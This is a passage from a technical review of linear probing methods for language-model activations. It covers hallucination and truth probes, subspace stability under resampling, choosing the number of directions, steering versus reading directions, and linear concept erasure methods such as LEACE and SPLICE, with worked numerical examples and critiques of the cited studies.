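In other data, the classes are easy to see without a supervised projection. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gave three models of similar size correct and incorrect answers from four benchmarks. Linear probes at the best layer reached an AUC of 0.904 to 1.000, and small neural networks improved on this by at most 0.01. Correct and incorrect answers formed distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot of layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the hardest benchmark. t-SNE is a non-linear method that does not use labels and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The clusters suggest that neighbours tended to share a label, whereas in the persona data nearest neighbours were a poor guide to the class.

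A t-SNE plot cannot show whether the leading principal components separate the classes. Marks and Tegmark's plots of the top two components are better evidence for this. A PCA control can fail in one dataset and succeed in another, depending on how much of the variance comes from the label.

Aiersilan also measured class separation without a classifier, as the distance between the class means divided by the spread within classes. In the TruthfulQA example, this ratio levelled off in the layers where probes did best. The ratio's trend across layers is informative, but a low value doesn't necessarily mean the classes are hard to separate. If each of 4,096 coordinates has a within-class variance of 1, the root-mean-square distance from the class mean is 64. Class means 4 apart then give a ratio of only 0.06, even though the Fisher direction classifies 97.7% of examples correctly.

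Each test set had about 80 answers, so a probe AUC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Reporting the layer with the highest test score also biases the results upward.

### Stability under resampling

If a subspace reflects the model rather than one particular sample, a similar one should appear in new data. Let the columns of U₁ and U₂ each be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspaces found in two samples. The overlap of the subspaces is the sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones, where d is the number of activation dimensions. For ten directions out of 4,096, that average is about 0.002. This measure is better than comparing eigenvectors one by one, because two eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can swap or mix while the plane they span stays the same.

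The two samples should not share examples, since shared examples increase the overlap between the two subspaces. High stability alone is not enough, because leading principal components are often very stable whether or not they separate the classes.

To test stability over a conversation, Sun and colleagues fitted one ten-dimensional subspace to all turns together and measured the share of the activations' squared length inside it at each turn. The share changed by less than 0.01 in every model, well below their preset limit of 0.05. But that limit was too loose. In Llama, the share fell by about 18% in relative terms, so it cannot have started much above 0.04, and even a fall to zero would have met the criterion.

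The AUC inside the subspace was a stricter test. Between the first and the fifteenth turn, it fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, while in Qwen it stayed near 0.643. Llama and Mistral therefore failed the second criterion, which required a change of at most 0.03. The subspace still separated the personas in both models, but less well.

### Choosing the number of directions

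Held-out accuracy is one way to choose the number of directions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, did this for ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018. They trained a projection together with a small neural network for each number of dimensions, then reported the smallest number whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the best. For parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, 4 to 10 dimensions were enough in every layer they tested. A control task, where each word had an arbitrary but fixed tag, needed 26 to 256 dimensions.

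The contrast did not hold for every task. When the network predicted which word another word depends on grammatically, the control in BERT needed 7 to 12 dimensions and the real task needed 13 to 20. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control was too easy. The number of dimensions needed also depends on the classifier. The Fisher criterion could use up to 44 directions for 45 tags, but a neural network can need fewer because its boundaries can be curved.

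A tolerance of 0.05 is loose when the best accuracy is 0.95, because it allows the error rate to double. A common alternative is the one-standard-error rule, which picks the smallest k whose validation accuracy is within one standard error of the best. With 500 validation statements and a best accuracy of 0.95, the cutoff is about 0.94.

A permutation test can also determine the number. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used one to study two-digit addition and multiplication in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They took activations at the equals sign and looked for 108 concepts, such as the carry or the last digit of the answer. For each value v of a concept, with mean activation μ_v and N_v of the N problems, they computed the row

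√(N_v/N) (μ_v − μ)ᵀ

If C is the matrix of these rows, then CᵀC = Σ_b, the between-class covariance, so the right singular vectors of C are the eigenvectors of Σ_b. Kumar and colleagues shuffled the concept values 1,000 times and kept the leading directions whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile of the corresponding singular values in the shuffled data.

Of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, 1,445 had at least one significant direction, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The median number of significant directions was nine, which is the maximum for a concept with ten values, such as a digit. A significant direction may still be little use for prediction, because with enough examples even a very small difference between means becomes detectable.

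Kumar and colleagues applied Fisher's discriminant only inside the retained subspace and only as a check, so its results could not change the selection. Its eigenvalues would be hard to interpret in the full space, because there are at most 3,023 multiplication problems for 4,096 coordinates. With fewer problems than coordinates, data piling would make the Fisher criterion infinite for almost any labels.

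For true and false statements, the permutation method can return only δ or nothing. Validation might still select k = 50 for the sPCA probe, because the regression may need many principal components to approximate a single class direction. The best k for the probe therefore does not estimate how many dimensions the model uses to represent truth.

Significant directions may also mainly reflect a different variable. On average, about 80% of concept pairs for addition and 90% for multiplication had subspaces that were closer together than random ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore fitted a geometric shape, such as a helix, to the activations for each concept, removed the directions of related concepts and fitted it again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the removal did not increase the evidence for the shape over a generic curve, so they classified the shape as inherited from the related concepts. This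 rule is strict for a quantity such as the last digit of a product, which is a function of other quantities in the analysis. For a truth probe, the equivalent precaution would be to remove the directions for negation and topic, then check whether true and false statements still separate.

### Reading directions and steering directions

The best direction for predicting a class from the activations may differ from the direction in which the activations shift when the class changes. In the example with Σ_w = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and δ = (4, 0), the mean is (2, 0) for true statements and (−2, 0) for false ones, and the Fisher direction is (1, −1). Steering along the Fisher direction also changes the second coordinate, which has the same mean in both classes.

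For instance, adding (2, −2) to the false mean gives (0, −2), where the score z₁ − z₂ is 2, the same as at the true mean. But the first coordinate is only halfway between the class means, and the second is two standard deviations below its mean in both classes. If the next layer depends only on the first coordinate, this shift has half the effect of adding δ. If it depends on z₁ − z₂, the two shifts have the same effect, though (2, −2) is shorter. The activations don't show which the next layer depends on, so a researcher has to try both shifts.

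In 2014, Haufe and colleagues drew a related distinction for brain recordings between a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the measurements, and a pattern, the way the signal appears in the measurements. For a probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to Σ_t w, whose entries are the covariances of each coordinate with the score. In the example, Σ_t = [[6, 1], [1, 1]] and w = (1, −1), so Σ_t w = (5, 0), which points along δ. The pattern for every Fisher direction also points along δ, because Σ_t(Σ_t⁻¹δ) = δ.

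The sPCA probe has a filter and a pattern too. Its filter is w = ∑ⱼ (θⱼ/√νⱼ) uⱼ. The uⱼ are almost exactly eigenvectors of Σ_t, so for small λ the pattern is approximately

∑ⱼ √νⱼ θⱼ uⱼ

The filter divides each regression weight by √νⱼ, while the pattern multiplies the weight by √νⱼ. If two components have eigenvalues of 100 and 5 and equal regression weights, the filter gives the second component about 4.5 times as much weight as the first, and the pattern gives it about 0.22 times as much. With k = 1, the filter and the pattern point along the same eigenvector.

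A pattern is only a correlation, and steering along it may fail. Braun studied steering vectors that average the activation differences between examples with and without a behaviour. On 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average may suit few of the examples. Braun also found that seven kinds of training prompt gave vectors with different directions but similar effects. Successful steering therefore does not show that a vector is the only direction the model uses, or the exact one.

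### The steering test in the Trilemma paper

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the directions from four of their probes influence the model's next words. They stopped each statement just before the words that settle its truth, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation of the last token at one layer:

z → z + κασ θ

Here θ is the probe's direction, κ is +1 or −1, σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on calibration data, and α is 1 or 3. (Their α is the product of σ and the α used here.) They then measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending with the same number of tokens.

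The quantity of interest is a difference between differences:

β₃ = (change for correct ending at κ = +1 − change at κ = −1) − (the same for the random ending)

Suppose a positive shift raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and a negative shift lowers it by 0.3, while the same shifts change the log-probability of a random ending by +0.2 and −0.1. Then β₃ is (0.5 + 0.3) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5. Subtracting the random ending's difference removes changes that affect all words alike.

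For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the five layers where the probe classified best and used the one with the median β₃. They divided the absolute value of β₃ by the residual standard deviation and pooled the results.

| Probe | Effect, α = 1 | Effect, α = 3 | 95% interval, α = 3 | Significant results, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |
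| SVM, "true" against the rest | 0.253 | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL, "true" against the rest | 0.350 | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |

TTPD had almost the same effect as sAwMIL, although it classified and transferred much worse. The SVM classified better than TTPD but had a smaller effect. A probe's accuracy therefore did not reliably predict how strongly its direction influenced the output. The effects also varied widely between models and datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.28 for sAwMIL.

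These numbers are weaker evidence of control over truth than they seem. The effect size is an absolute value and the significance test is two-sided, so a direction counts as a success even if it makes correct endings less likely when it should make them more likely. Noise also makes the average absolute value positive when the true effects are all zero. The comparison doesn't include random directions of equal length, which would show how large an effect an arbitrary shift produces.

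Another problem is that the size of the shift depends on how θ is scaled. Doubling both θ and the constant leaves a linear probe's classifications unchanged but doubles σ, so the shift becomes four times as long. Rescaling θ to length one before computing σ would prevent this, but the printed method omits this step. For the mean-difference probe, the printed algorithm defines the direction θ as the raw difference δ but computes scores along Σ_w⁻¹δ. In the two-coordinate example, those scores have a standard deviation of 8.9, so at α = 3 the formula would shift an activation by about 27 times the distance between the class means. The weak effect of this probe may therefore be due to the length of the shift, not its direction. Testing all the probes with shifts of equal length, or with shifts that change the score by the same number of standard deviations, would make the comparison clearer.

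### Why the sPCA probe could have taken part

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad excluded the sPCA probe on the grounds that it has no direction in the original activation space, but its eigenvectors and regression weights combine into one, the filter w. They did include TTPD, which has the same two steps, a projection (onto two directions) followed by a regression. One of TTPD's directions is a truth direction even before the regression, whereas no single sPCA eigenvector is meant to represent truth. This difference may explain the exclusion, but the sPCA probe can still be tested. A researcher could steer with both w and the pattern, and compare the effects with those of random directions inside the sPCA subspace. If the random directions had the same effect, the regression weights would have no special role in the model's output.

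### Removing a subspace

Steering adds something to an activation. Removal instead tests whether the model's normal behaviour depends on what the subspace contains. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and μ is the mean activation, the simplest version is

z → z − UUᵀ(z − μ)

One test is to replace every activation's coordinates inside the subspace with their average. Kumar and colleagues did this at the equals sign for the subspaces they had found. The share of correct answers fell by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 7.7 points when they removed only the directions that the fitted shape occupied. At layer 4, no average change in accuracy exceeded two points for the central concepts, so removing decodable information there hardly affected the model's answers.

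They also compared removing the probe subspace with removing random subspaces of the same dimension, measuring the change in the correct answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). For the central concepts, removing the probe subspace lowered the logit by 0.85 more. But nine random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average only 0.2% of the variance, and class directions may contain far more. Removing a subspace with similar variance, such as a set of other principal components, would be a stricter control.

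If removing the subspace has no effect, the model may still use the information, because other tokens or directions can carry it. If removal does have an effect, the cause could be another variable in the same subspace.

### Equivalent and non-equivalent erasures

Removing the direction that a probe uses does not always remove the class information. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the component along the Fisher direction (1, −1) leaves the component along (1, 1). The class means still differ along that direction, and a new probe reaches 81.4% accuracy. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, trains a new probe after each removal and deletes its direction too, until no probe succeeds. In this example, that would take two rounds and delete both coordinates.

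One removal is enough if it targets the mean difference, δ. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) starts from an earlier result that linear classifiers cannot predict a label if and only if the transformed activations have zero covariance with it. For two classes, the covariance between activations and label is a multiple of δ, so a projection only has to send δ to zero. The best linear probe, measured by loss, is then a constant prediction, though a single threshold may still beat chance accuracy if the classes differ in spread.

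Many projections send δ to zero, and they differ in what they do to the rest of the activation. Mean projection deletes the component along δ. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes and centred activations, its formula reduces to

z → z − δ (wᵀz)/(wᵀδ), where w = Σ_t⁻¹δ

LEACE thus measures the class signal with the filter w and subtracts it along the pattern δ. SPLICE, proposed by Holsteg and colleagues, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as whether a statement contains "not". The table shows the results of these methods on the example, assuming that the second label's covariance with the activations lies along (1, 2).

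| Removal | Result for (z₁, z₂) | Average squared change | Accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher direction | ((z₁ + z₂)/2, (z₁ + z₂)/2) | 2.5 | 81.4% |
| Mean projection | (0, z₂) | 6 | 50% |
| LEACE | (z₂, z₂) | 5 | 50% |
| SPLICE | (z₂/2, z₂) | 5.25 | 50% |

The last three results all contain the same information, the value of z₂. Holsteg and colleagues prove more generally that if two erasure projections send the same directions to zero, a linear model retrained on either output makes the same predictions, provided it has no penalty and its loss has a unique minimum.

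The equivalence does not hold if the retrained model has a penalty or if the researcher does not retrain. Language models are normally frozen when studied, so the choice of erasure method matters in the tests described here. If the next layer added the two coordinates, the sum would be z₂ after mean projection, 2z₂ after LEACE and 1.5z₂ after SPLICE. Holsteg and colleagues argue that SPLICE may cause fewer side effects because it preserves related information, but this depends on choosing the right label to preserve. An effect that appears with one erasure method but not another could come from how the method changed the rest of the activation.

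Removing the whole sPCA subspace would be a poor test of whether a model uses truth. With Σ_w = diag(100, 1), δ = (0, 4) and k = 1, this would delete the first axis and about 95% of the variance, yet a new probe on the second axis would still reach 97.7% accuracy. Any change in the model's output would come from something other than the class difference. With a larger k, the subspace might contain most of δ along with many unrelated features. Erasing only the projection of δ onto the subspace would be more informative. A new probe trained on the full activations would then show how much linear information about the label remains.
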